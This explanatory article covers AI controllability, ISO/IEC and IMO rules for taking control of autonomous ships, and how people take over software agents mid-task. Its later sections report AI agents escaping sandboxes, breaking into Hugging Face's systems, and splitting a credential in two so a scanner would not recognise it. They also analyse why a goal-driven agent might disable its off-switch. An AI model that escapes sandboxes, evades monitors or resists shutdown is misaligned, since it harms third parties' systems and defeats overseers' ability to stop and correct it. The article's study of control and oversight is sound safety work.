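# Controllability of AI systems and the human takeover of autonomous ships

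## Controllability, control rights and autonomous ships: the basic concepts

Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in its functioning. Intervening may mean correcting one decision, stopping the system, or taking control away from it altogether. Merchant ships are a good case for studying controllability because command at sea has long followed strict rules, under which one person is in charge and officers relieve each other by a set procedure. These rules are harder to apply when software steers the ship and people supervise it from an office ashore.

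The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as "limited" and reports that successful trials are increasing. In May 2026, IMO adopted the non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), whose objectives include human oversight and control, so a person must be able to intervene.

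### Who or what may intervene

The definition of controllability comes from ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued in 2022. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification on how an outside agent takes control, adopts this definition without stating who or what exercises control.

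The external agent can therefore be a machine. For example, a separate program on a ship might compare the planned track with the chart and stop the engines if the navigation software heads for a shoal. When it does so, the program is the controller. "External" means external to the AI component, so the controlling program may well run in the same rack of computers. IMO's Code similarly defines an agent as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions.

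A ship could therefore meet the definition of controllability even if no human could intervene. Controllability is a weaker property than human oversight, and ISO/IEC treat it as a technical prerequisite for oversight.

### The right, the means and the time

According to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), human controllability includes override options, enough awareness of the situation, and the authority to make the final decision. Each of these can fail separately, so a working override switch is not enough to give people control.

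A container ship could be steering itself through a strait at night, with one officer on board and an operator in a centre ashore, when its software fails to recognise a fishing boat about to cross ahead.

- The officer on board sees the boat ten minutes off and sits at a working console. But the company has assigned the steering to the centre ashore, and the software carries out helm orders only from the person logged in as controller. The officer has the means and the time and lacks the right.
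- Or the operator ashore holds the right and sees the boat just as early, on camera. The link delivers the pictures but drops every command on the way back. Here only the means are missing.
- Or the link is sound and the operator holds the right, but has been busy with another ship. The alarm comes ninety seconds before the last moment at which a turn would still clear the boat, and the operator needs two minutes to make sense of the screen. Only time is missing.

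A faster link would not have helped the officer on board, nor would a better company procedure have helped the operator whose command channel was not working. Control rights are the authority to issue commands that the system will carry out. The time budget is the interval between the call for a takeover and the last moment when action is still useful.

The basic definition of controllability mainly covers the means of control. ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, adds a time requirement (ISO/IEC, 2023). It defines *user controllability* as the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in a timely manner, and *intervenability* as the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard. A ship whose consoles all work can still have poor intervenability if the officer needs four minutes to intervene but has only two.

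In a transfer of control, one party releases the switches, functions or signal receivers through which commands reach the ship's system, and another party takes them. A takeover is a transfer in which an outside controller gains control that the system held, regardless of who starts it. A handover is a transfer started by the party giving up control. If software calls an officer to the helm and then releases control, the transfer is both a takeover and a handover.

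### Other things the word means

Control theory and road-vehicle safety use "controllability" in other senses. Readers can also easily confuse controllability with manoeuvrability, a ship-handling term for a different property.

In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems with inputs, a system is controllable if some input can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. By Rudolf Kalman's test, a linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x holds n state variables and u the inputs, is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. In naval architect Kensaku Nomoto's simplified model of ship steering, the turn rate r responds to the rudder angle δ according to T·dr/dt + r = Kδ, and the heading changes at the rate r. With heading and turn rate as the two state variables, B is (0, K/T) and AB is (K/T, −K/T²). These columns are independent whenever K is not zero,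 so the rudder can bring the ship to any heading and turn rate. This no longer holds when the ship is stopped, because no water flows past the rudder and K drops to zero. The calculation does not depend on who moves the rudder, so a ship whose software rejects every outside command can still pass the test.

Ship-handlers care about K and T themselves, which describe how hard a ship turns for a given rudder angle and how soon it responds. They call this manoeuvrability, or how well the ship answers the helm, and shipbuilders measure it at sea with turning circles and zig-zags. A laden tanker can be sluggish and still be fully open to a takeover, but its slow response leaves less time for the takeover because a turn must begin earlier to be useful.

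In road-vehicle safety, controllability is how likely the driver or other people involved are to avoid harm once a fault has put them in danger. Safety engineers classify hazards partly by this estimate. *Controllability and Driving Automation* explains that when a car drives itself and no human can intervene, analysts must either treat the event as uncontrollable, the worst case, or depart from the standard by using a different method. The same problem would arise on a ship with no one on the bridge.

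### Levels of automation

How much outside control a system allows depends on how much it does by itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC report, lists levels of automation derived from ISO/IEC 22989. The right-hand column below adds maritime examples that are not part of the standard.

| Level | What the system does | At sea, for instance |
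|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls the system | A sailor steers by hand |
| Assistance | The system assists an operator | A radar display warns of a close approach |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves; an external agent stays in control | An autopilot holds the heading |
| Conditional automation | The system sustains a specific performance; an external agent is ready to take over when necessary | Software navigates and avoids traffic, with an officer on call |
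| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without external intervention | Software sails the ocean leg, and a crew handles the ports |
| Full automation | The system performs its entire mission without external intervention | The ship sails from berth to berth by itself |
| Autonomy | The system can change its operating domain or goals without external intervention, control or oversight | The ship chooses a different trade |

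Conditional automation is the level at which an external agent must stand ready to take over. At the level below, that agent already has control, so no takeover is needed. At the levels above, the system does part or all of its mission without help. An officer at the conditional level has too little to do to stay absorbed in the navigation, but is still responsible for it and cannot leave it unattended.

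ISO/IEC (2022) and IMO define *autonomous* differently. ISO/IEC reserve the word for a system that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. They call systems at all lower levels of automation *heteronomous*, meaning that they operate under constraint from outside. IMO's Code uses *autonomous* far more loosely, for equipment that its makers have designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. This is very close to what ISO/IEC call *automated*. A ship that carries out its owner's voyage plan from Rotterdam to Oslo without help is autonomous to IMO but heteronomous to ISO/IEC, so calling a ship autonomous does not mean that it is beyond outside control.

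### The four degrees, and what replaced them

IMO developed a scale of its own during its regulatory scoping exercise, a review of how existing shipping treaties would apply to such vessels. The shipping news site gCaptain summarises the four degrees:

- Degree One: seafarers are on board, and automated decision support assists them.
- Degree Two: people operate the ship from another location, with seafarers on board.
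- Degree Three: people operate the ship from another location, with no crew on board.
- Degree Four: the ship's own systems determine its actions without human direction.

The scale mixes two questions, where the people are and how much the software decides. A ship that navigates by itself while its crew sleeps below falls somewhere between Degree One and Degree Four, although this arrangement is among the most likely to end in a hurried takeover.

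gCaptain also reports that the 2026 Code covers these four degrees. The Code's chapter of definitions does not bear this out. It contains no degrees, and defines instead *modes of operation*: the conditions under which a ship's functions run, autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board. This suits real voyages better. A crew might steer out of harbour, leave the open sea to software and give the approach to a centre ashore, so that no single degree would fit the whole trip. IMO accordingly asks for a description of the ship's limits in the different modes within one voyage, and applies the Code to individual functions even where people on board handle the others. The degrees are still handy as shorthand, and anyone reading work from before 2026 will need them.

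### The people and the rules

The master is the person in command of the ship, commonly called the captain. The title becomes harder to apply when no one is on the bridge. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists "master", "crew" and "responsible person" among the terms that the scoping exercise found to need clarification, particularly for Degrees Three and Four. IMO has since announced that, under the Code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board.

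The officer of the watch is the deck officer in charge of navigation on the master's behalf for a fixed period, commonly four hours. An officer in doubt calls the master. Seafarers had a protocol for transferring control long before software was involved. Under the international watchkeeping rules, the officer remains responsible even after the master arrives on the bridge, until the master expressly takes over and both understand that this has happened.

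A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from the ship from which qualified people, called remote operators, can operate some or all of the ship's functions. One centre may serve several ships, which saves labour, but an alarm can then reach an operator who is attending to another ship.

The collision regulations, or COLREGs, are the international traffic rules of the sea, and their present form dates from 1972. They require vessels to keep a proper look-out at all times and to act in ample time to avoid a collision. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side (the right-hand side when facing forward) must keep out of the way. The other must at first hold its course and speed. It may act once the first is plainly not giving way, and must act when the first can no longer prevent the collision alone. A person who takes over during such an encounter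 also takes over the vessel's obligations, and needs to know which stage the encounter has reached.

### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

That knowledge is part of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around the ship, what it means and what will happen next. IMO's definition has the same three parts, perception, comprehension and projection, which the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley made standard in the 1990s. Each part builds on the one before. An officer who sees a light off the bow (perception) cannot choose a sensible turn before recognising a trawler with its nets out (comprehension) and working out that it will lie across the ship's track in eight minutes (projection).

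People who only supervise a ship tend to lose the up-to-date picture of the situation that they would keep by steering it. This is the out-of-the-loop problem. People whom automation has relieved of a task notice trouble later and understand it more slowly than people who were doing the task. Their skills may also fade over months. They are then called on to take over when the automation meets something it cannot handle, which is when they have the most to catch up on.

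Better automation does not obviously solve this problem, and may make it worse. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) notes that developers design AI to minimise users' contributions, and treats it as a goal that users should not have to monitor the system in detail or intervene repeatedly. A design that achieves this leaves users with less practice and a less current understanding of events. An officer may also over-trust the system, relying on it more than its reliability warrants, and stop looking out of the window. Under-trust leads to needless control effort and worse joint performance of human and machine.

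An intervention can itself create danger. The Bureau of Indian Standards document gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot understand why the automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes the wheel. The driver has the right, the means and plenty of time to take control, and lacks only the information that explains the car's caution.

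## The ISO/IEC specification: how an outside agent takes control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary technical specification published in April 2024, sets out what an AI system needs before an outside agent can take control of it. It covers all kinds of AI, from credit scoring to vehicles. The ship examples below apply its terms but do not appear in it.

### When a system is controllable

ISO/IEC give two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to show its state to the controller well enough to be controlled. It must also be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions, and change state as a result.

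Either condition can hold without the other. A ship whose link delivers pictures but drops commands meets only the first. Another ship may carry out each helm order correctly while its display shows it two miles from its true position, so even a careful operator could steer it onto the rocks.

A controller can learn a system's state in three ways: by requesting particular values, by receiving signals the system sends, or by watching what it physically does. On a ship, the controller might query the planned route, receive an alarm, or check the radar. Watching the ship's physical behavior is the only method that still works when the software reports its state incorrectly.

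To control a system, an operator must know its expected state as well as its current one. ISO/IEC take their meaning of *control* from engineering, where it means comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting the difference. An operator who reads a heading of 075 degrees cannot tell whether it needs correcting without knowing the planned course.

Control can also fail on a system that meets both conditions. ISO/IEC consider control effective if at least the following hold:

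- The controller acts when the system can still serve the purpose of the control with acceptable side effects.
- The controller uses the correct span of control.
- The control works as intended.

In the ISO/IEC specification, *control points* are the switches, functions and signal receivers through which commands reach a system. The span of control is the subset of these that serves a particular purpose. To stop a ship, an operator needs control of the engine and probably the rudder, but not the ballast pumps. An operator who controls only the rudder has the wrong span for stopping, even if every rudder order goes through.

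The requirement that control work as intended is nearly circular, and nobody can confirm that it has been met until afterwards. Designers can do more about timing and span. They can build facilities specifically for control, or rely on ordinary functions that happen to serve the purpose. For example, an operator without a stop command might set the ship's present position as its destination. That could work, but perhaps nobody has tested how the software responds to that order at full speed.

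### Why the controller is a separate system

ISO/IEC hold that an AI system is controlled by an external agent, not by itself. When a manufacturer adds an override to navigation software, the result is therefore a "system of systems", in which one part implements the AI and the other provides controllability. ISO/IEC count the second part as the external agent, even if both parts come from the same supplier.

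The definition implies that the override must be outside the AI system, since otherwise the system would be intervening in itself. ISO/IEC note that controllability can matter for systems whose techniques do not allow full explanation or verifiable behaviour. A separate override is useful for such systems because the device that switches the rudder between the AI system's orders and the outside agent's can be simple enough to test thoroughly, even though nobody can check every response of a neural network that recognises other vessels.

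The two parts can still depend on the same hardware, even with a boundary drawn between them. If the override runs on the same computer as the navigation software, or takes its position from the same faulty receiver, one failure can disable both.

The definition also leaves it unclear who held control before a human took over, if an AI system never controls itself. ISO/IEC define a transfer of control as a change of controller, which suggests that some external agent already held it. Yet *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, a project proposal that the British Standards Institution (BSI) put out for comment, describes a transfer between an AI system and a human or another external agent. On a ship, the simplest solution is to treat the rudder and engines as the system under control. The navigation software and an operator ashore are then two possible controllers.

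### Safe, unsafe and out of control

The specification defines a state as a stage or phase of a system's operation. Speed and heading vary continuously, so designers have to divide them into a manageable number of states. ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful for the system's task, last long enough for people to test it and act on it, be observable by qualified people, and be reachable through defined operations.

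A safe state has no unwanted consequences or loss of control and does not lead to either. All other states are unsafe, including uncertain ones. For example, if nobody can tell whether a ship is heading for shallow water, its state counts as unsafe.

Safety is separate from correct operation. In an example from ISO/IEC, software that wrongly predicts that a borrower will default and blocks the loan has failed, but it has not entered an unsafe state. The reverse is more dangerous at sea, where an autopilot can work as specified while holding its set heading straight towards a shoal. An alarm that reports only malfunctions would not sound.

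A system is in an out of control state when it is unsafe and cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. The word "feasible" excludes orders that no ship could obey, such as stopping within its own length from full speed. ISO/IEC list interrupted communication, limited resources and security problems among the causes.

A controller's command, the system's own rules or an outside event can change the system's state, and the system may need time to adapt. ISO/IEC gives the example of an automated car that speeds up and has to adjust its stability settings as resistance changes. A heavy ship adapts far more slowly, so someone who takes over halfway through a turn gets a ship whose heading is still changing.

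If a change of state fails, the system may return to its earlier state and try again, which takes time. Some side effects are irreversible. For example, a ship that cancels a failed request for transfer cannot recover the sea room it used while waiting for an answer.

ISO/IEC count such losses as part of the *cost of control*, which covers the time, space, energy and materials that a controller spends, and any effects on the surroundings. An emergency stop takes fuel and sea room, and may endanger a ship following close behind. Transferring control also has a cost, even before the new controller gives any order. BSI wrote in the proposal that the cost of transfer determines how effectively a system achieves controllability. In the published introduction, ISO/IEC only invite developers and users to consider the cost, and say that a transfer should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time,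 space, energy and complexity.

Clause 6 of the specification has separate headings for the process of control, engagement and disengagement, uncertainty during transfer, the costs of control and of transfer, and collaborative control. Later clauses cover controllability levels and testing.

### A ship passes control to shore

The ISO/IEC specification calls releasing control points *disengagement* and taking them *engagement*. The transfer itself moves nothing, so a rudder that was five degrees to port beforehand is still there afterwards. Engagement can include a confirmation that the new controller has control.

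A finite state machine, a model with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, is a convenient way to examine how an outside agent takes control. Suppose a cargo ship with nobody on the bridge is crossing open water at 12 knots under its navigation software. A busy strait lies six nautical miles ahead, half an hour away, and the company wants an operator ashore to steer the ship through it. On board, a simple device called the selector sits between the controllers and the machinery and lets through commands from only one controller. The states and time limits are illustrative.

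| State | Whose commands reach the machinery | How the state ends |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous transit | The navigation software's | The software or the operator requests a transfer |
| Transfer pending | The navigation software's | The operator confirms, and remote control begins; or the operator refuses or 60 seconds pass, and the ship returns to autonomous transit, or enters fallback if the software cannot continue safely |
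| Remote control | The operator's | The operator returns control to the software, which must first pass a self-check; or the operator's signal is missing for five seconds, and fallback begins |
| Fallback | Those of a simple program that slows the ship and keeps it clear of known hazards | The operator confirms a takeover, and remote control begins |
| Out of control | Nobody's | Repairs restore a working controller |

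The ship can enter the out of control state from any other, for instance if the selector or the steering gear fails.

While the transfer is pending, the operator has live displays but cannot move the rudder. The software keeps steering, so the operator can study the traffic without leaving the ship unattended. If the operator does not answer within the minute, the ship will have covered about 370 metres and there will still be time to call someone else. There would be far fewer options if the operator failed to answer at the entrance to the strait.

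### How a transfer leaves nobody or two parties in control

Without a selector, the navigation software and the shore console would each have to keep its own record of who has control. One lost message could then make the two records differ.

Suppose the software releases the rudder and then sends the operator a message to take it. If the message never arrives, the operator keeps waiting, nobody controls the ship, and the rudder stays at its last angle.

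If the order is reversed, the operator takes control first and the software releases it when it receives an acknowledgement. If that acknowledgement is lost but later helm orders get through, both parties hold control. If the operator then turns the ship to starboard to avoid a ferry, the software detects a departure from the planned track and turns it back to port.

The number of possible faults grows quickly with the number of control points. Each point can be recorded as held by the software, the operator, both or neither, so a rudder, a main engine and a bow thruster have 4³ = 64 combinations. Only 2³ = 8 of these give every point exactly one holder. In two of those eight, the same holder has all three points. In the other six, control is divided between the software and the operator on shore. This can be deliberate, but it is dangerous if the operator believes that control of the whole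 ship has been transferred.

Two terms in ISO/IEC's vocabulary suggest a remedy. An atomic operation is one that the system either performs or does not perform, with no half-finished result. A transaction is a set of related operations with four properties, which would work as follows on the ship:

- *Atomicity*: the rudder, engine and thruster all change hands, or none of them does.
- *Consistency*: each has exactly one holder before and after the transfer.
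- *Isolation*: if a second operator requests control during the transfer, the two requests cannot mix.
- *Durability*: once the transfer is complete, a computer restart does not erase the record of who has control.

The selector can do this by keeping a single record for all three control points. The transfer then takes four steps:

1. The software offers control, and the selector gives the offer a number and a deadline.
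2. The operator checks the displays and confirms that numbered offer.
3. The selector changes the holder from "software" to "shore" in one atomic operation. From then on it rejects the software's commands.
4. The selector reports the change to both parties, and the operator's console shows "in control" only after this report arrives.

The software keeps control if the confirmation is lost, and the selector ignores a confirmation that arrives after the deadline. The record always shows exactly one holder of control.

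The operator can still be wrong about who has control. If the selector transfers control to the operator but its report is lost, the record lists the operator as the holder while the operator thinks the software is still steering. Another acknowledgement would not remove the problem, because that message could be lost too. This is the two generals' problem, in which two parties communicating over an unreliable link can never be certain that they agree, however many messages they exchange.

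A time limit can contain the damage. In the example, the operator's console sends a regular signal once it shows "in control". If five seconds pass without this signal, the selector starts the fallback program. The ship travels about 31 metres in that time, which is harmless in open water. But fallback also has side effects, because a ship that suddenly slows in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle.

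An all-or-nothing transfer with confirmation prevents the selector from recording the wrong number of holders, and the time limit shortens any misunderstanding. Neither shows that the operator understands the traffic, because someone can press "confirm" in two seconds and need two more minutes to find the ferry on the screen.

### Machine supervisors

Some dangers leave no time for a person to take over. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a functional-safety report that the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted, describes machines that can take over instead. The basic design pairs an AI component with a monitor and a back-up. When the monitor detects potentially unsafe behaviour, it switches to the back-up, which may be a simpler controller or a command to cut the power. According to the report, a design that tolerates failures is preferable to one that relies only on improving the AI.

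A monitor can check the AI component's inputs. Behaviour tested on one range of data may not carry over to unfamiliar data, so a ship's monitor might react to fog or ice that was absent from the training images. However, simple limits on the input are unlikely to catch every unfamiliar input. The AI's confidence is also an unreliable warning, because classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

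Alternatively, the monitor can check the output or the resulting movement of the ship, which requires allowing for momentum. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, a monitor for a moving system must switch to the back-up while the back-up can still reach a safe state. For example, a ship 500 metres from a shoal may already be too close to stop in time.

Suppose that a ship moves towards the shoal at speed v, that d is the remaining distance, and that full astern slows the ship at a constant rate a. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), which leaves a margin of

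h = d − v²/(2a).

At 12 knots, or 6.2 metres per second, with a = 0.02 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 950 metres. If the engine needs 30 seconds to go astern, the ship travels another 185 metres first. The supervisor therefore has to act at least 1,140 metres from the shoal.

Control engineers would call the margin h a simple barrier function. During full astern, d and the stopping distance both shrink at the rate v, so h stays constant. If h is zero or more when braking begins, the ship stops before the shoal. This guarantee holds regardless of why the navigation software chose its course, as long as the assumed braking rate is right and the chart shows the shoal.

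Such limits can be too strict. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that a tightly limited AI component may just imitate the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. For example, if a supervisor kept a ship within 50 metres of its planned track, the ship would rarely run aground but would have little room to avoid a ferry.

A supervisor may itself use AI, but its designers have to show that it is sufficiently independent of the component it monitors. Redundant networks can also vote on an output, but this helps little if they all make the same mistake. The report suggests using different development teams, training data, hardware and sensors to make shared errors less likely.

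Technical supervision is not always feasible, especially for highly complex decisions or for systems that have learned new behaviour. A rule for a crossing with five other vessels, each of which may turn at any moment, is much harder to write than a rule against running onto a charted shoal.

### When a human takeover adds danger

For such cases, the Bureau of Indian Standards describes a human supervisor who approves the system's decisions or intervenes in critical situations. A simulation can help by showing what would happen under different decisions. But a human in the loop sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough, and can add new risks. The report gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious automated car, unaware of the black ice.

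The car appears fully controllable because it shows its speed and lets the driver take over the steering by holding the wheel. Whether it meets ISO/IEC's requirement to show its state depends on what counts as the state. Speed and steering angle are enough to operate the car, but the driver also needs to know about the ice to operate it safely.

The same mistake could happen with a ship in a shallow channel. Ships sit lower in the water as they go faster, an effect called squat, so the navigation software slows the ship to keep the hull off the bottom. An operator ashore, who sees only a slow ship that is late for its berth, takes over and orders more speed. The ship runs aground even though the transfer of control worked perfectly.

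Blocking the takeover would protect this ship but would also prevent the operator from correcting the software when its depth data are wrong. Requiring a second confirmation for the higher speed leaves the operator in charge but adds a delay of a few seconds. Better still, the console could show the estimated clearance under the keel before the operator takes control.

### Unknown states and disobedient systems

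The ship's state machine works because its designer can list every state in advance. ISO/IEC concede that this may be impossible for AI, because nobody can fully determine a deep-learning model's possible outputs beforehand and unidentified states can therefore always exist.

This matters less for carrying out a transfer than for starting one. The selector's states describe who has control, and a designer can list them all without knowing anything about the neural network. But a transfer begins only when someone or something requests it. If the software fails to recognise a fishing boat on a collision course, the ship stays in "autonomous transit" and appears normal, and no rule in the table triggers a call to the operator. An independent radar monitor or an attentive person might notice the boat.

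The other assumption is that the system obeys. ISO/IEC's out of control state covers systems that *cannot* receive or execute an instruction. It fits less well when a system receives an instruction it could carry out but continues with its own task, as software agents sometimes do.

On the ship, the selector makes the navigation software's cooperation unnecessary. Once the record changes to "shore", any helm orders the software issues no longer reach the rudder. This protection fails if the software can reach the machinery by another route or change the selector's record. It may be able to do both if it runs with administrator rights on the same computer as the selector.

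## Taking over a software agent in mid-task

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks for a user with little supervision. Some agents operate a computer much as a person does, by clicking, typing and opening web pages. The user and the agent then work in the same windows and accounts, and they can interfere with each other, as a ship's navigation software and an operator ashore can.

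### Interruption and takeover

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems and found two ways for users to regain control. An interruption pauses or stops the agent. In a takeover, the user also takes control of the environment the agent was working in, or of some steps in its plan. With OpenAI's Operator, for example, the user takes control of the browser window the agent has been using. Cocoa, a research assistant, has a toggle that assigns each step to the agent or the user.

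If a person interrupts an agent but doesn't take over, nobody is working on the task. This is harmless if the agent was drafting a summary, but less so if it was halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early research agenda, makes the same point about cars and aircraft, which can be extremely unsafe if nobody controls them. It therefore treats shutdown as a kind of handoff, and suggests that a safe shutdown should leave things in a state from which a human controller can safely continue. At the time, there was little technical work on general methods for doing this.

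Either the human or the agent can start a takeover. In one mode of *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, an expert watches the agent and takes control when it makes a critical error or is about to do something irreversible. In another mode, the agent asks the expert to perform a step. Watching requires constant attention, while asking works only if the agent recognises that it is unsure, so it does not catch mistakes the agent makes confidently, such as paying for the wrong hotel.

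### What the person inherits

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to move a colleague's trip to Oslo back by one day. The agent has to change the flight, replace the hotel booking and tell the client. Twenty minutes later, the manager sees the agent paying for a hotel at the airport instead of one near the client's office, and takes over.

| Part of the task | State at the takeover | What the manager can still do |
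|---|---|---|
| Flight | The airline has changed the ticket | Change it back, for a fee |
| Old hotel room | The agent has cancelled it, and the hotel is now full | Look for another hotel |
| New hotel room | The agent has sent the payment, but no confirmation has arrived | Check whether the payment went through |
| Message to the client | The client has read it | Send a correction |

The browser shows its state and responds to the manager's clicks, which is roughly what ISO/IEC require of a controllable system. But it shows only the payment page, and the rest of the task's state is in the records of an airline, two hotels and an email provider.

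When a takeover interrupts an action such as the payment, Feng and colleagues note that the system may abort it at once, finish the current step, or let the user undo it afterward. Closing the page does not cancel a payment request that has already been sent, so a manager who then pays again may book two rooms. Finishing the step gives a clear result but buys the wrong room, and undoing the payment works only if the hotel accepts a cancellation. Developers can attach a unique number to each payment so that the hotel's server charges a repeated request only once, but this does not correct the choice of hotel.

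Other effects cannot be undone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent got around the restrictions of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and submitted its code to a public contest page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it.

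The manager also has to make sense of the agent's previous twenty minutes of work. The agent may have misread the address, or it may have found that every hotel near the client was full, in which case the manager will repeat the search for nothing. A log of the agent's reasoning could show which happened, but Feng and colleagues caution that the stated reasoning may not match what produced the action, and that too much detail overwhelms users.

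*Handoff Debt* (2026) measures the extra work this rediscovery takes. The researchers interrupt a coding agent and give its unfinished code to a successor, along with a more or less detailed record of the earlier work. They keep everything else the same, measure how many actions the successor takes and how much text it processes, and test whether its code solves the problem. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) separately scores whether a successor recovers the relevant evidence and whether it meets the task's requirements.

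The successor may also inherit mistakes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests agents that take over a failed task. Some get no warning, while others are told that the task contains serious errors but not where they are or what kind. The manager is in a similar position to the warned agents, knowing that the hotel is wrong but not whether the new flight is right. All three studies use agents as successors, so they offer ways to measure the problem but cannot show how long a person would need.

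*Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes giving users a live, editable display of what the applications actually contain, instead of having them passively watch the agent's steps. For the manager, this might look much like the table above.

### Too many agents to watch

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects figures published by AI developers about their internal agents. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 400 people working full time, and at least 998 of every thousand transcripts would still be unread.

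Pistillo and colleagues argue that with this much work to review, people must either approve work they have not properly checked or give the checking to more agents. Companies also have a reason to remove people from the process, because waiting for them slows the agents down. Anthropic has reported that its agents' sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input.

Speed is an older concern. ARCHES quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people and much faster machines have serious difficulties working together. If an agent can send fifty requests while a person reads one, something has to stop the agent before anyone understands what it is doing.

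The stop also has to reach every agent. ARCHES points out that powering a system down could fail if the system has already made and started copies of itself. A method for handing control to one person also may not work for several. Air traffic controllers who take over from an automated system have to agree who will handle which aircraft, and a team that takes over a hundred agents has the same problem.

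Even a single user may be busy with something else. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes one lasting representation of the task, through which the user can inspect its state, revise the goal or take direct control. The user sees the same representation whether they check in themselves or the agent calls for their attention, so they do not have to piece the task together from separate alerts.

Automated monitors can flag sessions for a person to review, but they may miss trouble if they check each action separately. OpenAI reports that one of its long-running agents disguised a credential by splitting it in two so that a scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but together the steps bypassed the control. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. It can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the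 session and may let the agent continue.

### OpenAI stops its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI had to halt agents that had escaped their isolated environments during internal cybersecurity tests and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant that access was. Staff closed the routes they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs.

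OpenAI therefore began to stop the runs on the day of the alert, which was at least seven weeks after the first sign of trouble. A faster stop command would have made little difference, because the people who could have used it did not know they needed to.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company halted and what it restored:

- Immediately after the incident, it paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code "fairly quickly", then decided separately when each type of work could resume.
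- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and the run was still on hold on 26 August.
- On 18 August, much of the work on Astra, an upcoming model with potentially critical hacking abilities, was still waiting for more secure environments. Safety and alignment work had priority.

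These accounts are OpenAI's own, and it does not say how many runs it stopped or how long "fairly quickly" was. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so detecting this incident again is easier than detecting an unfamiliar one.

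OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone meets the targets, which is one reason the company wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

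Anthropic already uses automatic stopping in some tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built the classifier after incidents of its own. While building it, the company paused cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, higher-risk training.

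Both companies could abandon most of the work they stopped, so nobody had to finish the agents' tasks. But stopping the runs did not undo what the agents had already done to other people's systems.

### Agents that may resist

An agent that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off. It may therefore have an incentive to prevent being switched off, even if nobody designed it to value its own survival. ARCHES calls a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with correction despite such incentives.

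One proposed solution, from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, is to make the agent uncertain about what its user wants. A simple version shows why this can help. Let U be the value of a planned action to the user, which the agent does not know exactly. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for the user, who stops it only when U is negative, the expected value is

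E[max(U, 0)],

which is never less than E[U] or 0. Suppose U is 10 with a probability of 70 percent and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, while leaving the decision to the user is worth 7.

If the agent is certain that U is 10, it gains nothing by waiting. If it also expects the user to stop it by mistake occasionally, it does better by disabling the switch. ARCHES also reports that the agent can again resist being stopped if the designers specify the uncertainty badly, and that too much uncertainty makes it perform worse.

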